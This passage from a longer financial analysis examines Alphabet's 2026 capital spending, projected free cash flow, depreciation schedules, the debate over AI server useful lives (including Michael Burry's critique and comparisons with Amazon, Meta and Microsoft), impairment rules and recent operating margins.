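Alphabet confirmed that the law affected its operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2025, the first quarter after the law passed. That quarter probably included savings on purchases made earlier in the year, which would also help explain why cash flow was so strong.

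Alphabet has not published the size of the benefit in 2026, so this is a rough estimate. Capex in the first nine months was $132 billion. If 60% of that went to servers and 77% of those servers are in the United States, the same as the US share of Alphabet's long-lived assets, the servers eligible for an immediate write-off cost about $61 billion. Deducting all of that at a 21% tax rate would save almost $13 billion in tax this year.

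The gain from the new law is probably smaller than estimated, because the old rules would have allowed part of the deduction in the first year and some of the servers may not be in service yet. But the estimate also leaves out research costs and any power or cooling equipment that qualifies. Without the law, the nine-month deficit of $4.8 billion would most likely have been several billion dollars larger.

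### What the plan implies for the fourth quarter

Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion on capex between October and December to meet its 2026 forecast. Operating cash flow doesn't come close to that in any quarter in the table, so a third consecutive deficit is very likely. Its size depends on operating cash flow, which Alphabet does not forecast. The next table shows free cash flow calculated under three assumptions, rounded to the nearest billion. Each range runs from the bottom of the capex forecast to the top.

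| Assumed operating cash flow in Q4 2026 | Amount, $ billion | Q4 free cash flow, $ billion | Full-year free cash flow, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in Q3 2026 | 42 | −21 to −31 | −26 to −36 |
| Same as in Q4 2025 | 52 | −11 to −21 | −15 to −25 |
| 13% more than in Q4 2025 | 59 | −4 to −14 | −9 to −19 |

The first assumption is pessimistic because it effectively repeats the Android fine. The third assumption applies the growth rate of the first nine months to the last three months.

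The second looks the most realistic. Without the fine, operating cash flow in the third quarter was $47.5 billion. In 2025 it rose by $4 billion from the third quarter to the fourth, and a similar rise this year would bring the fourth quarter to between $51 billion and $52 billion. If capex is also in the lower half of its range, free cash flow for 2026 would be between minus $15 billion and minus $20 billion, compared with $73.3 billion in 2025.

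Working capital could easily move that result by several billion dollars either way. It was $21 billion worse in the third quarter than a year earlier, and large TPU deliveries or supplier payments around the end of December could cause another swing. But even at the bottom of its capex range, Alphabet would need $68 billion of operating cash flow in the fourth quarter, 29% more than in the same quarter of 2025, for free cash flow to break even over the year.

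## How the spending becomes depreciation

Most of the $8.4 billion of depreciation that Alphabet recorded in the third quarter of 2026 comes from assets it bought in earlier years. Nearly all of that quarter's $51.4 billion of capital spending has yet to reduce profit. The timing will depend on what Alphabet bought, when each asset enters service and how long the company expects to use it.

### Useful lives and the straight-line method

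Alphabet uses the straight-line method, which spreads an asset's cost evenly over its useful life. The *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in Alphabet's annual report for 2025 lists the useful lives below. The last column shows the resulting depreciation for every $1 billion spent.

| Asset | Useful life | Yearly depreciation on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment | Generally 6 years | $167 million |
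| Data center and office buildings | 7 to 40 years | $25–143 million |
| Corporate and other assets | 2 to 25 years | $40–500 million |
| Improvements to rented buildings | The asset's life or the rest of the lease, whichever is shorter | Depends on the lease |
| Land | Unlimited | None |

The range of useful lives for buildings is very wide, and Alphabet doesn't publish an average. The short lives presumably apply to parts that wear out, and the long ones to the structure.

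Alphabet regularly reviews the useful lives of its equipment, considering technological obsolescence and its own plans. Its accounts are based on the assumption that AI servers will stay useful for six years, and the calculations below use the same figure, although critics doubt the servers will stay useful that long.

Google depreciates a server over six years. If the server runs longer than that, Google still pays for its electricity and upkeep but records no more depreciation on it.

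### Assets not yet in service

Depreciation starts when an asset is ready for its intended use, which can be long after Alphabet pays for it. A half-built data center earns no revenue to match against its cost. Alphabet lists data centers under construction and servers in assembly as assets not yet in service.

Assets not yet in service grew from $78.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $122.8 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Alphabet's second-quarter filing. Their share of the company's property and equipment, after depreciation, rose from 32% to 38%. Technical infrastructure in service grew by $43.5 billion over the same six months, about the same increase in dollars.

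Depreciation can start months or years after the money is spent, because a data center is usually built in phases over several years. Alphabet does not publish an average delay, but the June balance equaled 93% of the previous twelve months' capex, which suggests an average of a little under a year.

Servers probably enter service sooner after purchase than buildings do. Suppose servers take six months on average and everything else takes eighteen. With the 60/40 split between servers and other technical infrastructure, the June balance would consist of six months of server purchases ($48 billion) and eighteen months of other spending ($69 billion). The total of $117 billion is close to the actual $122.8 billion, so these delays are plausible. They would also mean that servers make up only about 40% of the assets not yet in service.

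On that estimate, the June balance will add about $13 billion a year to depreciation once all of it is in service, assuming useful lives of six years for servers and an average of 15 years for the rest. Annualized third-quarter depreciation was $33.5 billion, which already included depreciation on the part of the June balance that entered service over the summer.

Alphabet also adds some of its interest payments to the cost of assets under construction. It added $628 million in the first half of 2026, up from $171 million a year earlier. That interest will reduce profit later, as depreciation, rather than immediately.

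One weakness of the rule is that servers can become outdated before they are put into use. If a data center opens a year late, the servers meant for it still start with a full six years of useful life, even if better chips have come out in the meantime.

### Reported depreciation since early 2025

Alphabet's second-quarter filing gives depreciation for each half-year as a whole, so the table below shows quarterly averages for those periods. The third-quarter figures come from Rijo, and the fourth-quarter figure for 2025 is the annual total minus the total for the first nine months.

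| Period | Depreciation per quarter, $ billion | Capex per quarter, $ billion | Capex divided by depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 (average) | 4.7 | 19.8 | 4.2 |
| Q3 2025 | 5.6 | 24.0 | 4.3 |
| Q4 2025 | 6.0 | 27.9 | 4.6 |
| First half of 2026 (average) | 6.8 | 40.3 | 5.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 8.4 | 51.4 | 6.1 |

On Alphabet's February call, Ashkenazi said depreciation had risen 38% in 2025, from $15.3 billion to $21.1 billion. She expected its growth to accelerate in the first quarter of 2026 and to "meaningfully increase for the full year". She warned that energy and other data center running costs would rise along with depreciation.

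Growth has accelerated as she predicted. Depreciation was 43% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier and 49% higher in the third quarter. Depreciation for the first nine months was $22.0 billion, already more than in all of 2025. If the fourth quarter adds about $9 billion, the total for 2026 will be about $31 billion, 47% more than in 2025.

These figures slightly understate how fast depreciation on data centers and servers is growing. In March, Alphabet agreed to move GFiber, its internet service business, into a new company in which it will keep just under half the shares. Accounting rules require a company to stop depreciating assets it is about to sell, and GFiber's property was worth $7.1 billion in June. If Alphabet were still depreciating that property, total depreciation would probably be a few hundred million dollars a year higher.

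### Why depreciation will rise even if capex does not

Suppose Alphabet's capex stayed at $200 billion a year, with $120 billion of it for servers. Each year's servers would add $20 billion to annual depreciation for six years. In the sixth year, Alphabet would be depreciating six years' worth of servers at once, for a total of $120 billion a year, which is more than three times its current depreciation on everything it owns.

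If capex stayed level, servers would stop increasing total depreciation once each new batch replaced one that had reached the end of its useful life. Buildings last longer, so their depreciation would keep rising for decades. Total depreciation would eventually match capex, except for the money spent on land.

Capex is now six times depreciation, and the gap can close only if depreciation rises, capex falls or both. The ratio alone doesn't show how quickly depreciation will rise, because that depends on the assets' useful lives and when they enter service. Depreciation won't necessarily rise sixfold, since Alphabet may not keep spending at this rate for decades.

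### Which expenses include depreciation

The income statement in Alphabet's annual report doesn't list depreciation separately. The report's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* names it as a main component of two expenses, cost of revenue and research and development. Cost of revenue covers existing Google services, such as Search and Cloud, while research and development covers work on new and improved products.

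An AI server's depreciation therefore goes into cost of revenue when the machine serves customers and into research and development when it trains models.

In the first half of 2026, depreciation was $4.1 billion higher than a year earlier. Research and development accounted for $1.1 billion of the increase. Most of the other $3.0 billion was presumably in cost of revenue, though some may have been in marketing or administration, which also use office space.

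Depreciation has contributed more to the increase in cost of revenue than to the increase in research and development expenses. Cost of revenue, excluding payments to websites and distribution partners, rose by $8.9 billion, and depreciation accounts for up to a third of that. Research and development expenses rose by $7.9 billion, of which pay accounted for $5.3 billion and depreciation for about 14%.

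Alphabet also divides these costs among its businesses, generally by usage, headcount or revenue, and the split affects their reported margins. It keeps the cost of developing its general AI models at the company level.

From the 2027 financial year, a new accounting standard will require Alphabet to break down its main expense lines into categories, including depreciation. This will make it easier to see how much depreciation each line contains. Unless Alphabet adopts the standard early, the first breakdown will appear in the annual report it publishes in early 2028.

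### The yearly cost of $200 billion

Turning $200 billion, the middle of the 2026 capex range, into a yearly expense takes a few assumptions:

- All of the money goes into technical infrastructure, although in reality a small part pays for offices and other assets.
- Servers take 60%, or $120 billion, and have a useful life of six years.
- Data centers and networking equipment take 40%, or $80 billion, and have an average useful life of 15 years.
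- Nothing has any resale value at the end of its life.

Depreciation on the servers is then $120 billion ÷ 6, or $20.0 billion a year. Depreciation on the rest is $80 billion ÷ 15, or $5.3 billion a year. Once everything is in service, this one year of capex produces $25.3 billion of depreciation a year, more than Alphabet recorded on all its property and equipment in 2025.

The 15-year average is an estimate. It is lower than it would be for data centers alone because the 40% in Ashkenazi's split includes networking equipment, which has a six-year life. For example, the $80 billion might consist of $15 billion for networking equipment, $60 billion for buildings, power and cooling with an average life of 21 years, and $5 billion for land. The yearly charge would then be $2.5 billion for networking equipment, $2.9 billion for buildings, power and cooling, and nothing for land. The total of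 $5.4 billion is almost the same as the charge based on a 15-year average.

Alphabet's existing assets suggest the real average could be longer. In the first half of 2026, it had about $135 billion of servers and network equipment in service. Spread over six years, their cost would produce $11.3 billion of depreciation per half-year. Actual depreciation was $13.6 billion, which leaves only $2.3 billion for about $150 billion of buildings, land and other assets and implies an average life of more than 30 years for them. But Alphabet probably still uses some servers that are over six years old. These count toward the $135 billion without adding to depreciation, so the share from buildings is likely larger than this calculation shows.

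The total doesn't depend much on the exact average. An average of 10 years would raise it to $28.0 billion, and 20 years would lower it to $24.0 billion. Servers account for almost 80% of the total in the main example, so their useful life matters far more.

### When the cost of the 2026 program reaches profit

Alphabet will record only part of the $25.3 billion in 2026, because it buys assets throughout the year and many of them enter service later. The next table shows depreciation on the $200 billion under three assumptions about timing.

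| Depreciation on the 2026 program, $ billion | Everything in service on January 1, 2026 | Bought evenly through 2026 and used at once | Bought evenly through 2026, with delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 2.5 |
| 2027 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| 2028 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 24.7 |
| 2029 to 2031, each year | 25.3 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| 2032 | 5.3 | 15.3 | 22.8 |
| 2033 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| All later years together | 37.3 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
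| **Total** | **200** | **200** | **200** |

If Alphabet buys assets evenly through the year and puts them into service immediately, they are in service for an average of six months in 2026. That halves the first year's depreciation and moves the other half to the end of the assets' lives.

The column with delays uses the waiting times estimated earlier, six months for servers and eighteen for everything else. Only servers bought between January and June enter service in 2026. They make up half of the year's servers and run for an average of three months before the year ends. Their depreciation is half of $20 billion a year, multiplied by a quarter of a year, or $2.5 billion.

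Alphabet's spending is heaviest late in the year, so more of the depreciation will fall after 2026 than under this pattern. Depreciation can also begin before Alphabet pays, which partly offsets this delay. Some of the equipment behind June's $29.1 billion of unpaid bills may have been depreciating before it counted as capex.

Longer delays would temporarily lower Alphabet's depreciation. If everything in the 2026 program opened another six months late, the program would add $10.0 billion to depreciation in 2027 instead of $18.2 billion. But the idle assets would earn nothing, and Google might have to rent more third-party capacity in the meantime.

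### Depreciation for the whole company through 2029

To estimate the company's total, I would be guessing at more than useful lives, so the assumptions need spelling out.

- Assets already in service at the end of 2025 cost $24 billion a year at that point, which is four times the depreciation of the fourth quarter. This falls by $3 billion a year as older servers reach the end of their useful lives.
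- Servers make up 40% of the $78.6 billion of assets that were waiting at the end of 2025, and all of these assets start work after the same delays as before.
- Spending after 2026 has the same split, useful lives and delays as the 2026 program.
- Alphabet does not change its useful lives or scrap servers early.

The $3 billion annual decline is a rough figure. Servers and network equipment in service at the end of 2025 had cost about $122 billion, so they add at most $20 billion a year to depreciation, and nearly all of that has to end within six years. The decline will probably be slower at first and faster later, because Alphabet bought more servers in recent years than in earlier ones.

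| Depreciation, $ billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets in service at the end of 2025 | 22.5 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Assets waiting at the end of 2025 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| The $200 billion program of 2026 | 2.5 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 25.3 |
| **Total with no capex after 2026** | **30.0** | **45.8** | **49.5** | **47.2** |
| Capex of $200 billion a year from 2027 | 0 | 2.5 | 20.7 | 45.3 |
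| **Total with level capex** | **30.0** | **48.3** | **70.2** | **92.5** |
| Extra depreciation if 2027 capex is $300 billion | 0 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| **Total with $300 billion in 2027 only** | **30.0** | **49.5** | **79.3** | **104.9** |

Some totals differ by $0.1 billion from the sum of their parts because of rounding. The estimate for 2026 is about $1 billion below the $31 billion that Alphabet seems likely to report, which is close enough for a model this simple. The estimates for later years are much less certain.

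Even if Alphabet bought nothing after 2026, depreciation would keep rising until 2028, because much of what it has bought is not yet in use. A complete stop is very unlikely, since the company had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Rijo. But by this calculation, most of the increase in depreciation expected in 2027 comes from money Alphabet will have spent by the end of this year.

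If capex stays level, depreciation roughly triples between 2026 and 2029. Retirements do little to slow the increase, because they remove only $3 billion of depreciation each year. About $24 billion of new purchases would replace that amount, and Alphabet spent more than $24 billion on capex in the fourth quarter of 2025 alone.

Raising 2027 capex from $200 billion to $300 billion would add about $1 billion to depreciation that year, $9 billion in 2028 and $12 billion in 2029. If Alphabet also spent $300 billion in each of 2028 and 2029, depreciation in 2029 would reach about $115 billion. The capex forecast Alphabet is due to give early next year will therefore be much more useful for estimating profit in 2028 and 2029 than in 2027, when it will help little.

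## How long AI servers last and what a shorter life would cost

Alphabet depreciates its servers over an estimated six years, up from four before 2023. If AI servers lose their value sooner than Alphabet expects, it is reporting too much profit now and will have to report less later.

### From four years to six

In January 2023, Alphabet raised the useful life of its servers from four years to six, and that of some network equipment from five years to six. It expected the change to reduce 2023 depreciation on equipment already in service by $3.4 billion, according to the data center news site DCD. Alphabet (2024) reported that the actual reduction was $3.9 billion, which added $3.0 billion to net income.

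Total depreciation fell from $13.5 billion in 2022 to $11.9 billion in 2023, although the value of Alphabet's property and equipment grew by 19%. Under the old assumptions, depreciation would have risen to about $15.8 billion. The change in assumptions accounted for about 40% of that year's growth in operating income and added 1.3 percentage points to the operating margin. By coincidence, it also almost exactly offset the $3.9 billion that Alphabet charged for layoffs and office closures.

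Alphabet's capex rose only 2% in 2023, so it did not extend the lives to six years during a spending boom. But AI chips were probably a much smaller part of its equipment then than they are now. The company's annual report for 2025 still gives a life of "generally" six years, which leaves room for exceptions.

### What Amazon, Meta and Microsoft assume

Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, compared the server lives in the companies' latest annual reports.

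| Company | Server life | Latest change for servers | Effect on depreciation in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | From 4 to 6 years, January 2023 | $3.9 billion less |
| Amazon | 6 years, but 5 for some | Some from 6 to 5 years, January 2025 | $1.4 billion more |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most to 5.5 years, January 2025 | $2.9 billion less |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | From 4 to 6 years, July 2022 | No recent dollar figure |

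Amazon repeatedly lengthened the useful lives of its servers before shortening some of them. The last two extensions, from four years to five in 2022 and from five to six in 2024, reduced depreciation by $3.6 billion and $3.2 billion in those years, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. In 2025, Amazon cut the useful life of some servers and network equipment back to five years, which its annual report for that year attributes to faster technological development, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". The change added $0.2 billion to depreciation in the first quarter of 2025 and about $0.5 billion in the fourth, as Amazon bought more of this equipment.

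Amazon also decided to retire some equipment, including servers, earlier than planned, which cost it about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024.

Meta lengthened the estimated useful life of its servers on the same day that Amazon shortened the estimate for some of its own. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said the company expected to use both AI and other servers for about five and a half years before replacing them (Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business*). Meta had forecast that the change would reduce its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion. The actual reduction was $2.92 billion, which Hudson Labs found added $2.59 billion to net income.

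Amazon and Meta changed their estimates in opposite directions but now use similar ones, with five years for some of Amazon's equipment and five and a half for most of Meta's. Their businesses could also justify different estimates. Amazon rents servers to customers, who can ask for newer chips, while Meta uses its own to rank posts and advertisements and can move older chips to less demanding work. Google does both. Alphabet's six-year estimate is at the top of the range, so it has less margin for error than Meta if AI servers wear out or become outdated early.

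Sean's comparison, from October 2026, shows no newer change in server lives at any of the four companies. In July, however, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the company was extending the life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25 (PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*). Microsoft expected little benefit to operating income in the following year and a larger effect on its capex, according to techstock01's *Microsoft*.

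The capex effect comes from lease accounting. Microsoft counts finance leases as capex but not operating leases, and a lease is more likely to be a finance lease if it covers most of the building's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one. A longer building life can therefore lower Microsoft's reported capex even if the company uses just as much data center space, which makes the figure harder to compare with Alphabet's.

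### Michael Burry's argument

The best-known critic of these assumptions is Michael Burry, the *Big Short* investor who predicted the US housing crash. In a November 2025 post on X, he called extending useful lives to raise earnings "one of the more common frauds of the modern era." He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 through 2028 (Li, *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry accuses AI hyperscalers of artificially boosting earnings*). He also estimated that profits would be overstated by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta (Fortune, 2025).

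His argument has three steps:

1. Nvidia's chips and servers have a product cycle of two to three years.
2. Once newer chips are out, the older ones soon lose most of their economic value.
3. Companies that spread the cost over five or six years therefore record too little expense each year and too much profit.

Burry later shared larger estimates that assumed a life of 2.5 years, in which profits through 2028 were too high by 24% on average and by 62% at Oracle. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Reveals 'Sinister' Accounting Tricks of Mag 7 Firms* lists percentages for Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but none for Alphabet. It also says he argued that the companies' profitability "would vanish entirely", which doesn't follow from his numbers. If reported profit is 24% too high, true profit is 19% lower than reported, and even at Oracle it would be only 38% lower.

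The first step is largely right, and the pace may be even faster than Burry assumed. Google says its newest serving chip does the same work as the previous one for 44% less money. Google has a strong incentive to keep releasing better TPUs, and each one makes its older TPUs less attractive.

Burry also wrote that all the large cloud companies had lengthened the assumed lives of their servers while buying huge numbers of Nvidia chips. But Amazon had shortened the assumed lives of some of its servers ten months before he wrote this, and Alphabet's extension came before its spending took off. Alphabet's six-year assumption could still be too long for the servers it is buying now, even though it dates from before the boom.

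### Physical life and economic life

A server's physical life ends when it breaks down and is no longer worth repairing, but its economic life can end sooner, when the owner would do better without it. Darden's *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate*, a business school teaching case, asks how to account for a chip that works for ten years but becomes economically obsolete in two.

Breakdowns alone would have to be frequent to undermine the assumption that servers last six years. If 5% of a group of servers failed each year, and Google repaired none of them and retired the rest after six years, the average server would last 5.2 years. If 10% failed each year, the average would be 4.4 years. Repairs would lengthen both averages.

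Falling prices are a more serious threat, even to a server that never breaks. This example uses the same $60,000 server as the first, which earned $25,000 a year and cost $5,000 a year to run, but assumes that newer chips push down the price of its work by 20% every year. That rate is hypothetical but modest, because prices would fall by about 25% a year if Google released a chip with a 44% cost advantage every two years and competition forced sellers to pass the whole saving on to customers.

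| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $25,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 | $12,800 | $10,240 | $8,192 | $92,232 |
| Revenue minus running costs | $20,000 | $15,000 | $11,000 | $7,800 | $5,240 | $3,192 | $62,232 |
| Depreciation | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Operating income | $10,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | −$2,200 | −$4,760 | −$6,808 | $2,232 |

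The owner is right to run this server for all six years, because it always earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. Over that time it also recovers its purchase price, but only barely. Straight-line depreciation produces $16,000 of profit in the first three years and nearly $14,000 of losses in the last three. A fast-growing company owns mostly young servers, so its accounts would show a lot of the early profits and few of the later losses.

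Critics can therefore be right about early profits even if nobody switches off a server before it is six years old. Rajgopal (2026) similarly argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips still working does not prove the accounting is right. Ideally, he writes, a company would charge depreciation in step with the value it gets from the chip. He treats whether the chip was a good investment as a separate question, since a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still earn too little on it.

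### How well old chips are holding up

Nvidia replied to Burry that its A100 AI chips, released in 2020, were still running at high utilization and had "meaningful economic value", according to Dubach. Burry stood by his analysis and compared Nvidia to Cisco, the network equipment maker whose shares collapsed after the dot-com boom. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer, according to Rajgopal. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* shows that Microsoft had given much the same reason for extending the useful life of its servers.

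Nvidia and Microsoft both benefit if investors believe AI servers last a long time, but the A100 example is still good evidence against an economic life of only two or three years, because the chip was about five years old when Nvidia made the argument. High utilization doesn't show how much customers were paying, though. In the example above, the server is fully used in year six at a third of its original price.

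Alphabet's accounts contain some indirect evidence of how long its equipment lasts. When a company scraps a server, it removes that server's recorded depreciation from its balance sheet. At the end of 2024, Alphabet had recorded $79.4 billion of depreciation on the assets it was using. It added $21.1 billion in 2025, which would have brought the total to $100.5 billion if nothing had been removed, but the year-end total was $98.5 billion. Alphabet had therefore removed only about $2 billion, while the assets in use at the start of the year had originally cost $200 billion.

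Exchange rates and transfers can distort that $2 billion, but Alphabet could have been scrapping servers on a large scale only if the figure is far too low. It fits the other sign that the company still uses servers more than six years old. Neither is much of a guide to how long the machines it is buying now will last, because most of its AI servers are less than six years old.

The computing shortage makes all such evidence harder to interpret. While Google and its competitors can't get enough new chips, customers will pay for old ones they would otherwise reject. Rajgopal sees rental prices as a good outside check on how long chips stay useful, but he warns that shortages and gluts can distort prices in either direction. High rents for a five-year-old chip in 2026 show that it is useful during a shortage. Alphabet's latest servers will be that old in 2031, when supply may have caught up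 with demand.

A shortage of electricity and finished data centers can also shorten a server's life, because an old server takes up space that a better one could use. Replacing it early could then make sense even though it still works and earns money. If Google is short of chips instead, it will keep every old one running.

### Whether evidence about GPUs applies to TPUs

The A100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. There is no obvious reason why a TPU should break down much sooner, so evidence about physical life probably applies to TPUs reasonably well, though evidence about economic life applies less well.

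Many cloud companies rent out GPUs, and an owner who no longer needs them can look for a buyer. Google delivered the first TPU systems to customers' own data centers only in the second quarter of 2026, so the market for used TPUs must be tiny. Rajgopal notes that specialized equipment can be worth far less to a buyer than to its owner because nobody else needs it. Investors could therefore learn little about a TPU's value to Google from a low resale price.

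Google can move older TPUs from frontier models to simpler jobs because it designs the chips, writes much of the software and runs very large services of its own. This gives it more control over the chips' economic lives than a company that only rents out GPUs. The eighth generation has separate chips for training and serving, which could make reuse harder if a training chip turns out to be a poor choice for serving later.

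### What lives of five, four or three years would cost

If servers make up 60% of the 2026 capex, they will cost about $120 billion. The table shows how much their yearly depreciation rises as their useful life gets shorter, and compares the increase with operating income of $163 billion, four times the figure for the second quarter of 2026.

| Useful life | Yearly depreciation, $ billion | Increase over six years, $ billion | Increase as a share of operating income | Total increase by the end of 2028, $ billion |
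|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 20 | – | – | – |
| 5 years | 24 | 4 | 2.5% | 8 |
| 4 years | 30 | 10 | 6% | 20 |
| 3 years | 40 | 20 | 12% | 40 |

The last column is again based on even purchases through 2026 and a six-month delay, so by the end of 2028 the servers have been in service for two years on average.

Alphabet could easily absorb a five-year server life, which would reduce an operating margin of 34% by less than one percentage point. A three-year life would reduce it by about four points. These figures cover only one year of purchases, and the effect grows as Alphabet buys more. The next table shows total depreciation if Alphabet bought $120 billion of servers every January, starting with none.

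| Depreciation, $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-year life | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| 5-year life | 24 | 48 | 72 | 96 | 120 | 120 |
| 4-year life | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 3-year life | 40 | 80 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

With a three-year life, depreciation in the third year is $60 billion higher than with a six-year life. The difference disappears by the sixth year, when depreciation equals annual spending under either assumption. The choice of useful life therefore matters most while a company is expanding, as Alphabet is.

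Burry's $176 billion total now looks low if his premises are right. If servers last three years, Alphabet's 2026 servers alone would add $40 billion of depreciation by the end of 2028, while his total covers several companies and three years of purchases. He made the estimate about three months before Alphabet gave its first dollar forecast for 2026 capex.

A three-year life is a harsh assumption, though, partly because the table gives old servers no resale value. Steve Cooper, who writes about accounting for investors, makes this point in a reply to Burry (Cooper 2026, in *Hyperscaler depreciation*). A company that plans to sell a server after three years should subtract the expected sale price from the server's cost before calculating depreciation. If the $60,000 server will sell for $24,000, depreciation is $12,000 a year instead of $20,000.

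Cooper also thinks that useful lives depend on each company's plans, so different lives for similar equipment don't show that anyone is manipulating profit. He adds that companies that choose overly long lives will have to explain the extra expense later. That is a weak deterrent when the correction may be years away and today's profits are under close scrutiny.

He is more worried about the accounting rules. International standards require a company to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately, but US standards do not. Suppose $40,000 of the server's price is for chips that last four years and $20,000 is for parts that last ten. Separate schedules would give $12,000 of depreciation in the first year, compared with $10,000 if the company treats the whole server as a six-year asset. Cooper accepts that, for this reason, even an honest estimate may make early depreciation on AI equipment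 too low.

Five years seems a sensible, cautious assumption for Alphabet's AI servers. Amazon has adopted it for some equipment, and the A100s lasted at least that long. Four years is possible if prices fall quickly once the shortage ends. A life of three years or less would require chips to lose value much faster than older ones have so far.

### Why a shorter life would not change past cash flow

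If Alphabet shortened the useful lives it assigns to its servers, its operating income would fall, but the cash it pays for the servers it already owns would not change. Operating cash flow would barely change, because customers' payments and tax write-offs don't depend on the lives used in the accounts.

If Alphabet shortened its estimate of how long its servers last, US rules would require it to spread their remaining cost over the remaining years and leave past profits unchanged. Suppose a $60,000 server is three years old and has $30,000 left to depreciate over three more years, or $10,000 a year. If Alphabet cuts the total life to five years, depreciation rises to $15,000 a year for two years. If it cuts the life to four, the whole $30,000 falls into the next year, and profit that year falls much more than if Alphabet had assumed four years from the start.

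Alphabet would spend more cash only if it actually had to replace its servers sooner. At a steady $120 billion a year, it could maintain $720 billion worth of servers if they lasted six years, but only half as many if they lasted three. To keep the larger number running, it would have to spend $240 billion a year on servers alone. This is a much bigger risk to free cash flow than any change in an accounting estimate.

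### When Alphabet would have to record an impairment

An impairment charge is the expense a company records when it immediately reduces an asset's recorded value because it no longer expects to recover that value. The charge lowers profit but uses no cash. Alphabet tests its equipment for impairment when events suggest that it may not recover the recorded value, and it tests assets in groups if their cash flows depend on each other.

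To run the test, Alphabet first estimates the total future cash that the group of assets will generate, without discounting it for the wait. If the total is at least the recorded value, there is no charge. If it is less, Alphabet reduces the recorded value to fair value, which is roughly what a buyer would pay today.

A small change in a forecast can trigger a large impairment charge. Suppose a group of servers has a recorded value of $40 billion and would sell for $25 billion. If Alphabet expects the servers to generate $41 billion, it records no impairment, despite the lower sale price. If that estimate drops to $39 billion, Alphabet records a $15 billion charge, the full difference between the recorded value and the sale price.

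Google's servers are unlikely to reach that point soon. The same data centers support Search, YouTube and Cloud, so Alphabet may well test many of them together, and the cash from profitable services would count toward the total. If Alphabet records no charge, that is therefore weak evidence that AI servers are keeping their value.

A shorter useful life or a decision to retire equipment early would probably come first, as it did at Amazon. Alphabet warns in the *Risk Factors* section of its 2025 annual report that new technology or different plans for its network could change how long it benefits from its assets. Alphabet's 2023 change took effect at the start of the financial year, as did Amazon's and Meta's in 2025. If Alphabet follows the same pattern, a change for 2027 would appear in the results it publishes early next year.

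## Operating margins at Alphabet and Google Cloud

Alphabet's operating margin fell from 36.1% in the first quarter of 2026 to 34.0% in the second and 31.8% in the third. All three margins were higher than a year earlier, but the third-quarter margin was higher only because a fine had reduced the 2025 figure.

### One-off legal charges

Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the third quarter of 2026, to $40.6 billion, while revenue rose 25%. The comparison is misleading because a $3.5 billion European fine over advertising technology, recorded as an operating expense of Google Services, reduced operating income in the third quarter of 2025. Without the fine, the operating margin in the 2025 quarter would have been 33.9% instead of 30.5%.

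The third quarter of 2026 also had a smaller charge, the $1.0 billion that Rijo reports for two Digital Markets Act fines. Google appealed in October, and EU law gives companies a little over two months to appeal, so the charge almost certainly belongs in that quarter. The $5.2 billion Android payment needs no adjustment because Alphabet had charged that fine against profit in earlier years.

Both second quarters also need adjusting. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet set aside $1.5 billion for damages after a Swedish court ruled on a lawsuit by the price comparison company PriceRunner. According to Alphabet's second-quarter filing, its legal expenses were only $0.2 billion higher than a year earlier, so the 2025 quarter must have included about $1.3 billion of other legal costs. The table removes all four amounts. It uses the filing for the first two quarters and 凤凰网's revenue and operating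 income for the third.

| Operating margin | 2025, reported | 2025, without charges | 2026, reported | 2026, without charges | Change without charges, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 33.9% | 33.9% | 36.1% | 36.1% | +2.2 |
| Q2 | 32.4% | 33.7% | 34.0% | 35.3% | +1.5 |
| Q3 | 30.5% | 33.9% | 31.8% | 32.6% | −1.3 |

Without these charges, the margin was flat through the first nine months of 2025. In 2026 it started well above that level and ended below it. Third-quarter operating income excluding the charges grew by 20%, more slowly than revenue.

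### How much of the fall depreciation explains

Depreciation rose from 5.5% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 6.6% a year later. The next table compares depreciation with other costs, again excluding the fines. Traffic acquisition costs are Google's payments to websites and distribution partners. The depreciation and stock pay figures come from Rijo.

| Share of revenue | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change, points |
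|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic acquisition costs | 14.5% | 12.8% | −1.7 |
| Depreciation | 5.5% | 6.6% | +1.1 |
| Stock pay | 6.2% | 6.8% | +0.5 |
| All other costs | 39.8% | 41.3% | +1.4 |
| **Operating margin** | **33.9%** | **32.6%** | **−1.3** |

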